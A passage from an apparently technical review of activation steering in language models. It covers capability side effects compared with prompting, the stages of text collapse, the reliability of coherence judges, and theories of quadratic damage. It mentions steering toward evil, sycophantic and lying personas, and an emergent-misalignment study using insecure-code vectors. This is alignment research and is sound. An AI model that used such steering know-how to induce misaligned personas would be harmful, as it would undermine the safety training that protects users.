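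Several newer steering methods beat prompting on the AxBench score. But on both models, any of these methods that expressed the concept more strongly than the best prompting method also had a larger composite side effect. A-PSR, one of the strongest, learns both a direction and how strongly to apply it at each token. In the 9-billion-parameter model, it raised the concept grade by 1.30 out of 2, with a composite side effect of 0.12.

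Results for the 2-billion-parameter model show how large the differences are. Each figure is a change from the unsteered model on a scale from 0 to 2, at the strength with the best combined score:

| Method | Gain in concept | Loss of relevance | Loss of fluency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt written for each concept | 0.96 | 0.11 | 0.01 |
| Fixed prompt template | 0.77 | 0.30 | 0.02 |
| LoRA | 1.08 | 0.30 | 0.03 |
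| Mean-difference vector | 0.31 | 0.27 | 0.26 |
| A-PSR | 1.31 | 0.48 | 0.07 |

The mean-difference vector, which is close to CAA, had a third of the effect of a well-written prompt and did more damage on both measures. A-PSR had a larger effect than any prompt, but its answers were the least relevant to the instruction. Among the prompts, the fixed template lost almost three times as much relevance as the one a language model wrote for the concept.

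A steering strength that looks acceptable on one set of prompts may be too strong on another. Yang and colleagues kept the same strengths and switched from English prompts to Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish ones. The mean-difference vector produced about as much of the concept as before, but its loss of relevance rose from 0.27 to 0.61 and its loss of fluency from 0.26 to 0.58. The loss of relevance from the tailored prompt also rose, from 0.11 to 0.20.

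Capability doesn't always fall steadily as steering gets stronger. Very weak steering sometimes improved scores on unrelated tests. Reversing the direction removed or reversed the improvement, so it depended on the direction and wasn't a general effect of disturbing the model slightly.

These comparisons mostly concern topics and types of text, which are closer to the Golden Gate Bridge than to honesty. A prompt can name a topic, so we might expect prompting to do especially well here. The summaries from Braun and colleagues are a useful check because they include sentiment and readability, which are ways of writing. Prompting had a negligible effect on their quality. In Llama 1B, it moved the average sentiment from −0.08 to 0.27, while steering moved it to 0.20 with a multiplier of 1 and to 0.79 with a multiplier of 2. Steering could therefore have a larger effect than prompting in a small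 model, but in larger models the two had about the same effect.

Steering can be weaker when it is combined with prompting. In Gemma 12B, steering alone needed a multiplier of about 1.5 to shift sentiment by 0.5, while steering with a matching prompt needed a multiplier of only 0.5. At the same multiplier, the combination damaged the text more than steering alone, so combining them helps only if the multiplier is lowered. Braun and colleagues found that moderate steering with a prompt gave the best balance between control and quality.

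### Removing a trait is a different test

Most of this evidence is about adding something to the output, while developers often want to take something away, such as sycophancy. Macocco, Rodríguez and colleagues (2026), in *On The Effectiveness-Fluency Trade-Off In LLM Conditioning*, tested both. They compared prompting, fine-tuning and three steering methods, including CAA, on four models of up to 14 billion parameters, each in a base version and an instruction-tuned version. (A base model has only learned to continue text, while an instruction-tuned one has had further training to answer requests.)

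In one task, the models had to include one of 60 concepts, such as carrots, in their answers to general prompts. Prompting and fine-tuning produced more of the concept and more fluent text than steering. In the other task, the models had to avoid toxic language when given prompts designed to provoke it, and all three steering methods did better than prompting and fine-tuning.

This is the best result for steering in the comparison, but it covers only one trait and simple prompts. We also don't fully know how much steering degraded the answers, because the language model that graded them often refused to score instruction-following in the toxicity task. Steering could have removed toxic language partly by making the answers less relevant.

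The same study found that steering towards a concept barely worked in instruction-tuned models. Their answers stayed fluent and were mostly indistinguishable from unsteered ones. This appears to conflict with Raj, who changed the behaviour of four instruction-tuned models. The push may have been too weak for the models in the first study, which would explain both the small effect and the preserved fluency. The methods also differed, since Macocco and colleagues applied CAA to the attention output in every layer, whereas Raj added one vector to the residual stream at a single layer.

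### Why the reported losses differ so much

Much of the disagreement comes from how researchers chose the steering strength. Raj discarded any setting that might lower scores on the protected tests by more than a set limit, which guaranteed small losses on those tests. Sprejer and colleagues used a default strength that nobody had tuned to protect MMLU scores. The losses of under 3 points and 18 points are therefore compatible, because only the first was measured at a strength chosen to limit the loss.

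The type of test probably matters almost as much. A multiple-choice question requires only a choice, while a GSM8K problem requires a written solution, and steering affects every token of it. As an invented example, if steering added a 0.1% chance at each token of a mistake that ruins the answer, it would spoil 0.1% of one-token answers but about 10% of 100-token solutions. This could explain why Raj's settings preserved MMLU scores but lost 10 points on GSM8K. It could also explain some of the large losses from Auto Steer, since Sprejer and colleagues had their models write out their reasoning on MMLU. The calculation assumes that the model never recovers from a mistake, so it probably exaggerates the effect.

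The loss also depends on which direction is amplified. With Auto Steer's default settings, the 8B model lost far more accuracy when steered toward humour than toward concision. An average over many behaviours may therefore be a poor guide to how much steering for honesty degrades a model, so claims about alignment directions need measurements on those directions.

The effect of model size is harder to assess because most of the measurements come from open models with fewer than 15 billion parameters. The largest open models in these studies have 70 billion, and the only commercial model is Claude 3 Sonnet, from early 2024, so none of the studies covers a model as capable as the leading ones of 2026. Braun and colleagues found that larger models kept their summaries coherent at steering strengths that ruined those of smaller models, and suggested that the additional layers can absorb more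 of the disturbance. But a 70B model still lost 12 points with Auto Steer, so size alone doesn't make steering safe. Braun and colleagues also found that prompting improved more with size than steering did, so steering could become less damaging in larger models and still be a worse choice than prompting.

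## How does the text itself break down?

Steered text tends to break down in a regular order as the steering gets stronger. The amplified theme first appears out of place in otherwise good answers, then replaces the subject, and finally the model repeats itself, breaks off or writes gibberish. Some answers skip stages, as when somewhat stronger steering took the Eiffel Tower Llama straight from the intended answer to gibberish.

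### From intrusion to gibberish

A short example from Claude 3 Sonnet shows the early stages of breakdown. In the appendix to *Evaluating Feature Steering*, Durmus and colleagues (2024) asked the model to complete the sentence "I asked the nurse a question, and" while amplifying a feature labelled "gender bias awareness". Without steering, the model offered six completions, five with a female nurse and one with a male nurse. At a strength of 5, it gave a single completion with a female nurse and added a note about nursing being a historically female profession. At 12, it greeted the user, talked about the number of women in elementary teaching, and ended with "in't we?" without completing the sentence.

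The answer at strength 5 still does what the user asked, and 5 is the edge of the range in which Anthropic found little effect on MMLU. So a theme can intrude at strengths that barely change test scores. The answer at 12 is nearly fluent, but it no longer does the task or mentions the nurse. Both are single outputs chosen as illustrations, so they don't show how often either failure happens.

Intrusion can also involve invented facts. In the summaries that Braun and colleagues studied, models made up facts more often when steered for sentiment than when steered for readability. This makes sense because a more cheerful summary of a news story may need good news that the article doesn't contain, while simpler wording needs no new facts. A summary with invented facts can still be fluent and on topic, so a reader would have to check it against the article to notice them.

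With stronger steering, the summaries turned into strings of words associated with the trait. Steering towards toxicity degraded the text most, and models often repeated toxic keywords in loops. With the other traits, the text declined more gradually. At the highest strength, steering towards a topic became less effective because the text was too degraded to be about it.

A longer series of outputs comes from Izawa, Minegishi and colleagues (2026), in *Steering at the Source*. They told Qwen2.5 7B in its system prompt to be humorous, asked it how to recycle household items, and added a humour vector at increasing strengths. With no vector, the model wrote a jokey but usable list. At a multiplier of 1, confused jokes about Bruce Willis crowded out most of the advice. At 2 and above, the text was mostly the word "like". The researchers did the same with a defeatist persona they called "loser",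 asking what to tell colleagues after missing a deadline. GPT-4.1-mini, an OpenAI model, scored each answer from 0 to 100 for the trait and for coherence:

| Multiplier | Humorous: trait | Humorous: coherence | Loser: trait | Loser: coherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 87.9 | 78.3 | 53.8 | 89.5 |
| 1 | 91.2 | 45.6 | 89.1 | 70.8 |
| 1.5 | 86.9 | 10.7 | 90.1 | 58.8 |
| 2 | 68.8 | 2.2 | 94.9 | 52.8 |
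| 2.5 | 55.9 | 0.3 | 95.8 | 37.1 |

The system prompt had already made the first answer funny, so a multiplier of 1 raised humour by only about 3 points, while coherence fell by about 33. At higher multipliers, humour fell too. The defeatist answers became vaguer and more rambling, but they were still English sentences at a multiplier of 2.5.

In the most extreme cases, a model may stop producing language altogether. In *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment*, Cao, Lou and colleagues (2026) recorded an answer from Qwen3.5 27B that began with the same formatting tag four times in a row. At a higher strength, its answer to the same prompt began with a line-break tag followed by end-of-text markers. By contrast, some of Raj's steered outputs failed to end.

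### Repetition collapse and truncation collapse

*Generation Collapse in Contrastive Activation Addition Steering*, a study from the 2026 ICML machine-learning conference, focuses on these last stages. It uses CAA to steer Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on seven alignment-relevant behaviours while the model writes open-ended answers. The study defines quantitative criteria for two types of failure: repetition collapse, in which the model gets stuck repeating itself, and truncation collapse, in which the answer breaks off.

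*Agent MechSuits* (2026), a separate study of steering in command-line agents, gives verbal definitions of two similar failures. A repetition loop means the same sentence or phrase appears at least three times, with at most minor changes. Truncation means an output stops mid-sentence and no later step contains a complete sentence. The language model that checks for collapse must ignore contradictions, self-doubt and other incoherence. Under these rules, neither Claude's answer about elementary teachers nor Golden Gate Claude's pretzel recipe would count as a collapse. Many answers could therefore be off topic even when the collapse rate is low.

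The ICML study found that collapse began abruptly under certain conditions. Some behaviours were more vulnerable than others, and vulnerability depended on whether the vector was added or subtracted. Differences in vector length may partly explain the variation between behaviours, but they can't explain the difference between adding and subtracting, because αv and −αv are equally long. A developer who finds a safe strength for reducing a behaviour therefore can't assume that the same strength is safe for increasing it.

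### Extreme personas break sooner than neutral ones

Izawa and colleagues found a pattern in this asymmetry using vectors for six personas (evil, sycophantic, hallucinating, humorous, passionate and loser) in Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. To make each vector, they ran the model on 20 questions under ten system prompts, five asking for the persona and five for a neutral alternative, and took the difference between the average activations for the two sets of prompts. They then steered the model in both directions on 20 new questions under the same ten prompts, giving 200 answers per setting, and averaged the results of five runs.

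Coherence eventually fell in both directions, but it fell earlier and more steeply when the researchers pushed towards the persona than towards neutral. This held for all six personas in both models.

This is encouraging for alignment, since developers would mostly want to steer toward the neutral side. The neutral prompts in the sycophancy set are instructions to put accuracy and honesty first, even if that means disagreeing with the user, so subtracting the sycophancy vector is fairly close to increasing honesty. The safe range seems wider in that direction, though still limited.

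Standard tests mostly missed the damage. MMLU scores changed by no more than 0.5% for every persona except hallucination, even at steering strengths where the text was incoherent. Izawa and colleagues computed perplexity by feeding the steered text back into the unsteered model. In Qwen, perplexity worsened by a similar amount in both steering directions, although the loss of coherence differed between them. In Llama, perplexity followed coherence more closely. Scores on IFEval, a test of following explicit instructions, declined modestly, but coherence collapsed at strengths too low for IFEval to show a problem.

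The stable MMLU scores seem to conflict with the steep fall that Anthropic measured outside its safe range. This may be partly because Anthropic also steered the model while it read the question, whereas Izawa and colleagues steered only the response. The steering strengths aren't comparable either, so Anthropic may have steered more strongly.

### Why writing can fail when test answers don't

A multiple-choice answer is usually a single token, and it can stay correct under mild steering. If steering lowers the probability of the correct letter from 90% to 70%, that letter is still the most likely one. A long written answer contains many tokens, so steering has many more chances to cause a mistake.

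The earlier estimate of how such mistakes add up assumed the same risk at every token. But one mistake can make the next more likely, because each token becomes input for the next, and attention also draws on earlier activations that steering has already shifted. Repetition is the clearest case. *Bayesian Repetition Penalty* (2026), which covers text generation in general rather than steering, attributes runaway repetition partly to positive feedback in attention, where each repeated token in the context makes another repetition more likely until the model can't stop.

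A simple model shows how suddenly this can take over. Suppose that at each sentence a model has a probability p of starting to repeat itself and, once it is repeating, a probability q of getting out again. Over a long text, the share of sentences that are repetitions approaches

share = p / (p + q)

With invented values of p = 1% and q = 50%, the share is about 2%. If steering raises p to 3% and lowers q to 10%, the share rises to 23%, and with p = 5% and q = 2% it reaches 71%. Even then, the probability of going wrong at any one sentence is only 5%, so a test of single sentences would show little wrong. A gradual change in the two probabilities could look like an abrupt collapse in long answers.

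The ICML study offers some support for compounding. Steering only the early tokens reduced collapse and still changed the behaviour, perhaps because the model keeps the tone of its opening without further steering. But steering fewer tokens is also a smaller intervention, so this result doesn't prove that feedback causes the collapse.

Models sometimes recover while the steering is still on. McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) steered models off topic and looked for explicit restarts, such as "wait, that's not right". Llama 3.3 70B restarted in 3.8% of cases and smaller models did so less often, so explicit recovery is too rare to save most answers. Feedback can also help, since a few on-topic sentences make further on-topic sentences more likely. However, the researchers' control experiments suggest that this doesn't fully explain how the model keeps resisting the steering.

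### From 313 coherent answers to 4

Cao and colleagues measured the decline in a larger model, Qwen3.5 27B. They made their vectors by fine-tuning a copy of the model on insecure code and subtracting the original model's activations from the copy's. They gave the steered model 313 prompts, and GPT-4o-mini scored the coherence of each answer from 0 to 100. Answers that scored above 50 passed.

| Steering strength | Answers that passed | Average coherence |
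|---|---|---|
| 1 | 313 of 313 | 94.05 |
| 3 | 63 of 313 | 26.43 |
| 5 | 4 of 313 | 4.30 |

These strengths don't carry over to other experiments. Cao and colleagues added a vector at each of the first 16 of the model's 64 layers. Each vector was the difference in the residual stream at that layer, which would already include much of the difference from earlier layers. Adding all 16 probably counts the same shift many times, so even a strength of 1 may be a larger change than it sounds.

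The sweep used a harmful direction, which limits what it can show about honesty or neutrality. Repeated tags and nearly empty answers have no obvious connection with insecure code, so a benign vector could plausibly cause the same failures, though perhaps at a much higher or lower strength. Cao and colleagues also made vectors from a copy of the model fine-tuned on secure code, and all 313 answers passed when they applied these at a strength of 3. But they applied them at four middle layers rather than 16 early ones, so we can't tell whether the direction or the choice of layers kept the text coherent.

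The prompts may also have hidden some degradation at low strength. All 313 were requests that a safe model should refuse, and a clear refusal counts as coherent. Refusals are often short and formulaic, so a perfect pass rate at strength 1 doesn't guarantee that the model could still write a long explanation.

In their main experiments, Cao and colleagues steered the model only while it read the prompt and wrote the first few tokens of its answer. If the sweep followed the same schedule, the model went on producing nonsense after the steering had stopped. The first tokens may have been too garbled for the model to continue sensibly, or attention may have kept drawing on the shifted activations from the prompt. Either way, limiting steering to the early tokens wouldn't protect the text if the steering were strong enough.

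### How far can we trust the coherence scores?

Izawa et al. and Cao et al. both used a language model to judge coherence. Izawa et al. instructed the judge to reserve a score of 100 for answers with no hallucinations or other signs of confusion, but also said that a completely incorrect answer could score 100. A made-up fact could therefore lower the score or leave it unchanged. This is a particular problem for the hallucination persona, because successful steering may count as a loss of coherence.

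Style can affect the coherence score too. Izawa and colleagues treat a score of 80 as coherent enough, yet the humorous recycling answer scored 78.3 before they added any vector. The judge may have mistaken some of the jokes for rambling, which could exaggerate the difference between extreme and neutral personas, but this can't explain an answer made up mostly of the word "like".

The judge can also score text too highly. With the passionate persona, the model's post about saving a local bookshop ended up in capitals, repeating "YOU GUYS!" The judge gave it about 85, higher than the usable recycling list.

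Izawa and colleagues checked the judge against three people, who picked the more coherent answer in each of 60 pairs. Their choices matched the judge's 91.7% of the time on average, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. But every pair set an answer that had scored above 80 against one that had scored between 10 and 30. The check shows that the judge can distinguish good text from very bad text, which is enough to trust a fall from 313 passing answers to 4. To find where the breakdown begins, researchers need a judge that can distinguish an 80 from a 60, which the check didn't test.

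Studies also use different pass marks, which adds to the uncertainty. The "loser" answer at a multiplier of 2 scored 52.8, which would pass Cao and colleagues' mark of 50 but fail Izawa and colleagues' mark of 80.

Without using a judge, Braun and colleagues measured the share of two-word sequences in a summary that were distinct. "Like like like like like" scores 1/4 because its four sequences are identical, while an ordinary sentence scores close to 1. Of their quality measures for Llama 8B, this one changed most under moderate steering. It catches repetition that perplexity can miss, but Claude's answer about elementary teachers would still score well. To detect lost content, Braun and colleagues compared each summary with a reference summary of the same text, but most open-ended requests have no such reference.

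## Why does the damage overtake the benefit?

According to one theory, the benefit of steering at first grows in proportion to its strength, while the damage grows with the square of the strength. Suppose, using invented numbers, that steering at strength r improves behaviour by 10r points and reduces capability by r² points. At r = 1, the model gains 10 points and loses 1. At r = 5, it gains 50 and loses 25, but going from 5 to 6 adds 10 points of benefit and 11 of damage. At r = 10, the benefit and the damage are both 100 points. This comparison assumes that a point of behaviour is worth a point of capability. The strength at which the damage overtakes the benefit depends partly on how much we value each.

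*Tradeoffs Between Alignment and Helpfulness in Language Models with Steering Methods* (Wolf, Wies and colleagues, 2024) derives this pattern from a few assumptions about how steering changes the model's next token. A second theory, from 2026, derives a similar curve in a different way. Developers can't use either theory to work out in advance how strongly to steer a particular model.

### What the theory assumes

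The argument is about the model's last step. From the final activation, the model computes a score called a logit for every possible next token and turns the logits into probabilities:

p(token) = exp(its logit) / (sum of exp(logit) over all tokens)

Raising one token's logit by x multiplies its probability, relative to any other token's, by eˣ.

Wolf and colleagues add a vector of length r at each of several layers. They make three assumptions about what this does to the final activation:

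1. The final activation changes by a vector of length λr, where λ is a constant, so doubling r doubles the change.
2. On questions related to the trait, this change raises the logit of every aligned answer relative to every misaligned one by at least Δ per unit of length.
3. On unrelated questions, it shifts the logits of the likely answers at random, with a standard deviation of σ per unit of length. It doesn't favour the correct answer over the wrong ones.

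Steering plausibly separates aligned from misaligned answers, because researchers build the vectors from examples of each. The assumption that it affects unrelated answers randomly rests on the idea that a push towards harmlessness has nothing to do with, say, medical genetics.

### How the benefit grows

The behaviour score B is the probability of an aligned answer minus the probability of a misaligned one, so it runs from −1 to 1. Take a model that scores B₀ = −0.5 without steering. It gives a misaligned answer 75% of the time and an aligned one 25% of the time, which makes the odds 3 to 1 in favour of misalignment. Steering divides those odds by at least exp(Δλr). Converting the new odds back into a score gives

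B ≥ tanh(Δλr/2 + arctanh B₀)

where tanh is an S-shaped function that rises from −1 to 1 and arctanh is its inverse. The theorem as printed is slightly different:

B ≥ tanh(Δλr + arctanh B₀)

It omits the division by 2 that appears at the end of the proof in the paper's appendix. This error changes the strength needed for a given effect by a factor of two, but doesn't change the shape of the curve.

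In the middle of the S, each increase in strength improves behaviour by about the same amount. The curve flattens near 1, because a model that almost always gives aligned answers has little left to gain. It is also flat near −1, where a model hardly ever shows the trait. If a model gives an aligned answer once in 200 tries and Δλ is 0.5, the printed bound reaches zero when r is about 5.3, compared with about 1.1 for a model that starts at −0.5. Steering for a very rare trait may therefore damage other abilities well before it changes the behaviour much.

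### Why random noise lowers accuracy

It may seem that random shifts should cancel out. They don't, because probabilities depend on the exponential of the logit.

Suppose a model gives the correct answer a probability of 80% and two wrong answers 10% each. Steering raises the logit of one wrong answer by 0.5 and lowers the other by 0.5. Their relative weights change from 10 each to about 16.5 and 6.1, while the correct answer's stays at 80. The total is now about 102.6, so the probability of the correct answer falls to 78%. With shifts of 1 it falls to 72%, and with shifts of 2 to 52%. The losses are about 2, 8 and 28 points, so doubling the shift roughly quadruples the loss.

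For small x, eˣ + e⁻ˣ is approximately 2 + x², because the terms proportional to x cancel and the term proportional to x² remains. The shifts grow in proportion to r, so the damage grows with r².

Wolf and colleagues turn this into an upper limit on the probability of a correct answer:

P(correct) ≤ P₀ / (P₀ + (1 − P₀) × α(1 − ε) × (1 + (λσβ)²r²/2))

The symbols mean the following:

- P₀ is the probability of the correct answer without steering.
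- ε is the total probability of the unlikely tokens, about which the theory assumes nothing. The ten likeliest tokens typically leave an ε of about 0.1.
- λ and σ are the constants from the assumptions, and β is the typical shift of the wrong answers relative to the correct one, in units of σ. The product λσβ sets how fast the damage grows.
- α measures how tight the bound is. It is not the steering strength, which is r here. Some wrong answers gain on the correct one and others lose ground to it, and α is the smaller group's share of the likely wrong answers' probability, so it can't exceed 0.5.

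The proof works only if both groups contain wrong answers. With T likely answers, the chance that one group has none is 2/T, so the bound holds with probability 1 − 2/T. That is 80% for ten likely answers but only 50% for a question with four options.

### A worked example

Take B₀ = −0.5, Δλ = 0.5, P₀ = 0.8, α = 0.5, ε = 0.1 and λσβ = 0.33. At r = 5, (0.33 × 5)²/2 is about 1.36, so the limit on correctness is 0.8 / (0.8 + 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.9 × 2.36), or about 0.79. The other values come out as follows:

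| Strength r | Behaviour at least (printed theorem) | Behaviour at least (with the division by 2) | Correctness at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.50 | −0.50 | 0.90 |
| 2.5 | 0.60 | 0.08 | 0.87 |
| 5 | 0.96 | 0.60 | 0.79 |
| 10 | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.58 |

In the printed version, raising the strength from 2.5 to 5 raises the behaviour bound by 0.36 and lowers the correctness bound by 0.08. Raising it from 5 to 10 adds only 0.04 to the behaviour bound and lowers the correctness bound by 0.21. The damage overtakes the benefit because the damage accelerates and the benefit levels off. With the division by 2, the benefit levels off at twice the strength.

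These figures are upper bounds on correctness rather than predictions of it. At r = 0, the bound is 0.90, while the model's true correctness is 0.80. The bound doesn't drop below 0.80 until r is about 4.7, so the theorem is consistent with weaker steering leaving correctness unchanged or even improving it.

The theorem also can't guarantee that weak steering does little damage. An upper limit of 0.87 on correctness at r = 2.5 is compatible with a true value of 0.85 or 0.40. Wolf and colleagues conclude that steering improves alignment with little damage over some range, but an upper limit can't establish this, so the support has to come from experiments.

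### Tests on Llama 2

Wolf and colleagues ran their main experiments on two versions of Llama 2 13B. They steered the base version towards refusing harmful requests and rejecting racist statements, and the safety-trained chat version away from both. They built each vector from 128 pairs of contrasting texts, using the main direction along which the pairs differed rather than the average difference used in CAA.

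They measured behaviour on 100 harmful instructions and 100 racist statements. In all four experiments, the score followed a roughly S-shaped curve, and a strength of 2.5 was enough to change its sign. Fitting the theorem's curve to the results gave a Δλ between 0.5 and 3, but estimating Δλ directly from the model's final activations gave only 0.1 to 0.4. The researchers explain that the direct estimate must hold across the whole range of strengths, while most of the change in behaviour happens in a narrower range where the answers separate faster. If they fitted the printed formula, correcting it would double the fitted values and widen the gap between the two estimates.

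For the harmful requests, the S-shape is also weaker evidence for the theorem than it looks. The model always chose its most likely next token, so its answer to any one request would flip between compliance and refusal at a particular strength. As the paper acknowledges, the smooth curve comes from averaging over requests that flip at different strengths, but the theorem predicts a smooth curve for each request.

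To measure the damage, the researchers applied the same vectors while the model answered 100 MMLU questions in each of three subjects: international law, medical genetics and high school computer science. The average probability of the correct letter was highest near r = 0 and fell on both sides toward the 25% expected from guessing. At r = 2.5 the loss was still fairly small. The fitted values of λσβ were between 0.33 and 0.66, and direct measurements of the noise gave 0.1 to 0.4. The chat version's scores on HumanEval, a set of programming problems, also peaked near r = 0 and fell on both sides.

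So these models had a useful range, at least for these behaviours and tests. But we can't infer much about the cause from a parabola near zero, because almost any smooth curve looks like one close to its peak.

### A second route to the same curve

Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026), in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, obtain a quadratic cost without assuming random noise. They study a simplified model in which a concept is a set of tokens, every context belongs to one concept, and training has reproduced the probabilities in the data perfectly. Steering with a difference of averages, as in CAA, then has a simple effect:

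new probability of a token ∝ old probability × exp(r × M)

where M is how much more likely the token is in examples of the concept than in the contrasting examples, measured as an average difference in log-probability.

Here is an invented case with three possible next words, in which M is 0 for "the", 1 for "happy" and 2 for "joyful":

| Strength r | "the" | "happy" | "joyful" |
|---|---|---|---|
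| 0 | 90% | 8% | 2% |
| 1 | 71% | 17% | 12% |
| 2 | 35% | 23% | 42% |
| 3 | 9% | 15% | 76% |
| 5 | 0.2% | 3% | 97% |

As the steering gets stronger, "happy" first becomes more likely and then gives way to "joyful". Taimeskhanov and colleagues prove that the probabilities of most tokens rise and fall in this way, and that words outside the concept peak at a lower strength than words within it. At strengths between those peaks, the model favours the concept but can still produce several different words. At higher strengths, the token with the highest M takes over. This could help explain why heavily steered text often repeats one word, since the same push acts at every position and would keep favouring the same token.

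The peaks also occur at different strengths in different contexts, so a single strength is unlikely to be best for all prompts. This is consistent with the Eiffel Tower Llama, which required different strengths for different questions.

For overall performance, the researchers use cross-entropy, which is the logarithm of perplexity. At low strength it rises by approximately

increase = ½ × V × r²

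where V is the variance of M among the likely next tokens, averaged over contexts. The cost is therefore highest when the vector treats the likely words in ordinary text very differently from each other.

There is no term proportional to r because the model has already learned the data perfectly, so its loss is at a minimum. Moving a short distance from a minimum in any direction raises the loss only slightly. This result is stronger in one respect than the correctness bound from Wolf and colleagues, because it gives the actual damage at low strength rather than a limit on it, but it applies to a much simpler model.

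Taimeskhanov and colleagues tested their predictions on eleven real models, from a one-layer network with 9 million parameters to Qwen3 8B, using 12 concepts such as joy, evil, lying and sycophancy. In every model, cross-entropy on a million tokens of web text was lowest near zero steering and rose as they steered in either direction. MMLU scores also fell as they steered towards evil.

At high strength, cross-entropy stopped rising and levelled off. The paper shows that this happens because the model normalises its activations. Once the added vector is far longer than the original activation, only the vector's direction matters, and the model gives the same next-token probabilities whatever the prompt. Wolf and colleagues instead assume that the final change keeps growing as λr. They make this assumption only for small strengths, but rely on it when they discuss the limit of very strong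 steering. Both theories still predict about 25% accuracy on a four-option test with evenly distributed correct letters. Wolf and colleagues' theory predicts this because the model's preferences become random, while the other theory predicts it because the model has the same preferences on every question.

The two theories agree that the benefit follows an S-shaped curve. In experiments on real models, this prediction held in most cases, though the curves were less clean for lying than for joy. The main test was also lenient, because the language model used to judge the outputs accepted any word linked to the concept, even in a nonsensical sentence.

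The theory fits honesty less well than joy. A model can express joy with joyful words, but no set of words makes a statement true. When the researchers steered models towards lying at a strength of 200, the most likely next tokens included "thieves", "absurd" and "truth", which are associated with lying but are not themselves lies.

### How far the argument reaches

Random noise moves a model towards guessing, which harms it on questions it usually gets right and helps slightly on those it usually gets wrong. Suppose a model gives the correct answer to a two-option question a probability of 80%, and noise shifts the difference between the logits by 1 in either direction with equal chance, so the average shift is zero. That probability becomes about 92% or 60%, which averages 76%. If the model starts at 20%, the same noise raises the average to 24%. A capable model has more to lose from such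 noise because it is usually right.

Real side effects aren't purely random, though. Wolf and colleagues checked their assumption by pooling the logit shifts of the ten most likely tokens over many questions, and found a roughly bell-shaped distribution. But pooling can hide a consistent bias. If steering always favoured the letter A, it would help on questions where A is correct and hurt on the others, and the shifts relative to the correct answer could still average out to zero.

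Later studies do find systematic effects. For example, *Don't Lose Focus* (2026) traces part of the damage to changes in which earlier tokens the model attends to, and *The Sharp Directions Are Against You* (2026) finds that a few sensitive directions cause a disproportionate share of the change in output. The damage can still grow quadratically despite these effects. *Minimizing Collateral Damage in Activation Steering* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) defines damage as the average squared change along other features. This damage depends heavily on the direction of the push, but doubling the size of the push in any one direction quadruples it.

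Yang and colleagues sometimes found that very weak steering improved scores on unrelated tests, and that reversing the direction could turn these gains into losses. These results are harder for the two theories to explain, because an effect that changes sign with the direction has a part proportional to the steering strength r, and neither theory includes one. The theory of Taimeskhanov and colleagues allows for such a part in practice, because a real model isn't at a perfect minimum on every benchmark. For some tasks, the damage from weak steering could therefore begin in proportion to r, just as the benefit does.

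The correctness bound is also weak for long answers. Wolf and colleagues extend it to an answer of N tokens by applying it at each token in turn, but it then holds with a probability of at least 1 − 2N/T. If T, the number of likely tokens at each step, is ten, this guaranteed minimum is 20% for a four-token answer and zero for a five-token answer. The HumanEval results are therefore evidence that the same pattern appears in longer outputs, but they do not test a guarantee of the theorem.

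The promised benefit is also unreliable at high strength. Wolf and colleagues argue that strong enough steering guarantees an aligned answer to any prompt, including one designed to defeat the model's safety training. But their main proof compares only aligned answers with misaligned ones, so it doesn't cover gibberish. An extended version includes neutral answers but assumes that steering favours aligned answers over those too. Izawa and colleagues found that humour scores fell under strong steering, which shows how this assumption can fail. Both theories also treat steering only as a change in token probabilities. They leave out how the later layers process an abnormal activation, and *Why Steering Works* (2026) attributes the damage to that processing.

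The theory gives the shape of the trade-off but not its scale, which depends on constants that vary with the model and the vector. In the worked example, raising λσβ from 0.33 to 0.66, the other end of the fitted range, lowers the correctness bound at r = 5 from 0.79 to 0.58. The fitted values of Δλ differ by a factor of six. This variation is consistent with Raj's finding that the usable range differs between models and behaviours. Researchers can only find the constants by steering the model and measuring the results. Taimeskhanov and colleagues suggest using the theory only to narrow the search, by first finding the strength at which the output clearly degenerates and then testing weaker settings against a limit on the loss.

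## Why do unusual internal states make the model fail?

The usual explanation is that strong steering gives the model's later layers inputs unlike any they received in training. Experiments that move steered activations back towards normal ones suggest that this is part of the cause. But the added vector could also do similar damage by crowding out the information already in the activation, or by containing a small part to which the later layers are extremely sensitive.

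### Inputs outside the training range

Training adjusts each layer to work on the activations that real text produces, but doesn't correct how the layer handles other activations. Suppose a feed-forward unit switches on when some component of the activation passes 12, and that in ordinary text this component stays between 0 and 10. The unit never switches on during training, so its effect on the output could be anything. Amplifying the direction enough to raise the component to 20 would switch the unit on at every token.

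Many researchers think that normal activations fill only a thin region of activation space, with far fewer dimensions than the space itself. They call this region the activation manifold and activations outside it off-manifold. If the region is curved, this could also explain why weak steering does little harm. Imagine that in two dimensions all normal activations lie on the curve y = x²/20. Starting from (0, 0), a push of 2 along the x-axis ends 0.2 below the curve, a push of 4 ends 0.8 below, and a push of 8 ends 3.2 below. Doubling the push quadruples the gap, which matches the quadratic growth in harm that Wolf and colleagues derived from random noise.

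The off-manifold account explains gibberish better than it explains digression, which can happen when an activation is normal in general but wrong for the context. Golden Gate Claude turned a pretzel recipe into a fluent description of a bridge, so the later layers evidently still processed the clamped feature as being about the bridge.

### Preference, utility and validity

Xu and colleagues turn the off-manifold account into formulas in *Why Steering Works*. They first separate what steering should change from what it should leave alone. For each question they take two acceptable answers that differ in the trait, such as a positive and a negative restaurant review, and compute the probability that the model gives to each:

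preference = log( P(positive answer) / P(negative answer) )

utility = log( U / (1 − U) ), where U = P(positive answer) + P(negative answer)

Preference and utility are both log-odds, so an increase of about 0.7 doubles the odds. Suppose a model gives the positive review a probability of 3% and the negative one 1%. Its preference is log 3, or 1.1, and its utility is −3.2. If steering changes the probabilities to 0.9% and 0.1%, preference rises to 2.2, but utility falls to −4.6 because the combined probability of the two reviews drops from 4% to 1%.

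Xu and colleagues interpret utility as the ability to write a coherent and relevant answer, but utility measures the probability of two particular answers, so it would also fall if steering led the model to write a different, equally good review.

They then make two assumptions. The first is that when the model handles an input well, the activation almost always lies on or near the manifold. The second is that the later layers process an activation less reliably the further it lies from the manifold. They call this reliability validity, and model its average at steering strength m as

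D(m) = (1 + (m − m₀)²/L)^(−p)

Here m₀ is the strength at which the steered activation meets the manifold, L sets how far validity extends on either side of that point, and p sets how quickly it fades further out. All three take separate values for positive and negative steering. Preference and utility then follow from validity:

preference = (a × m + c) × D(m) + b

utility = k × D(m) + d

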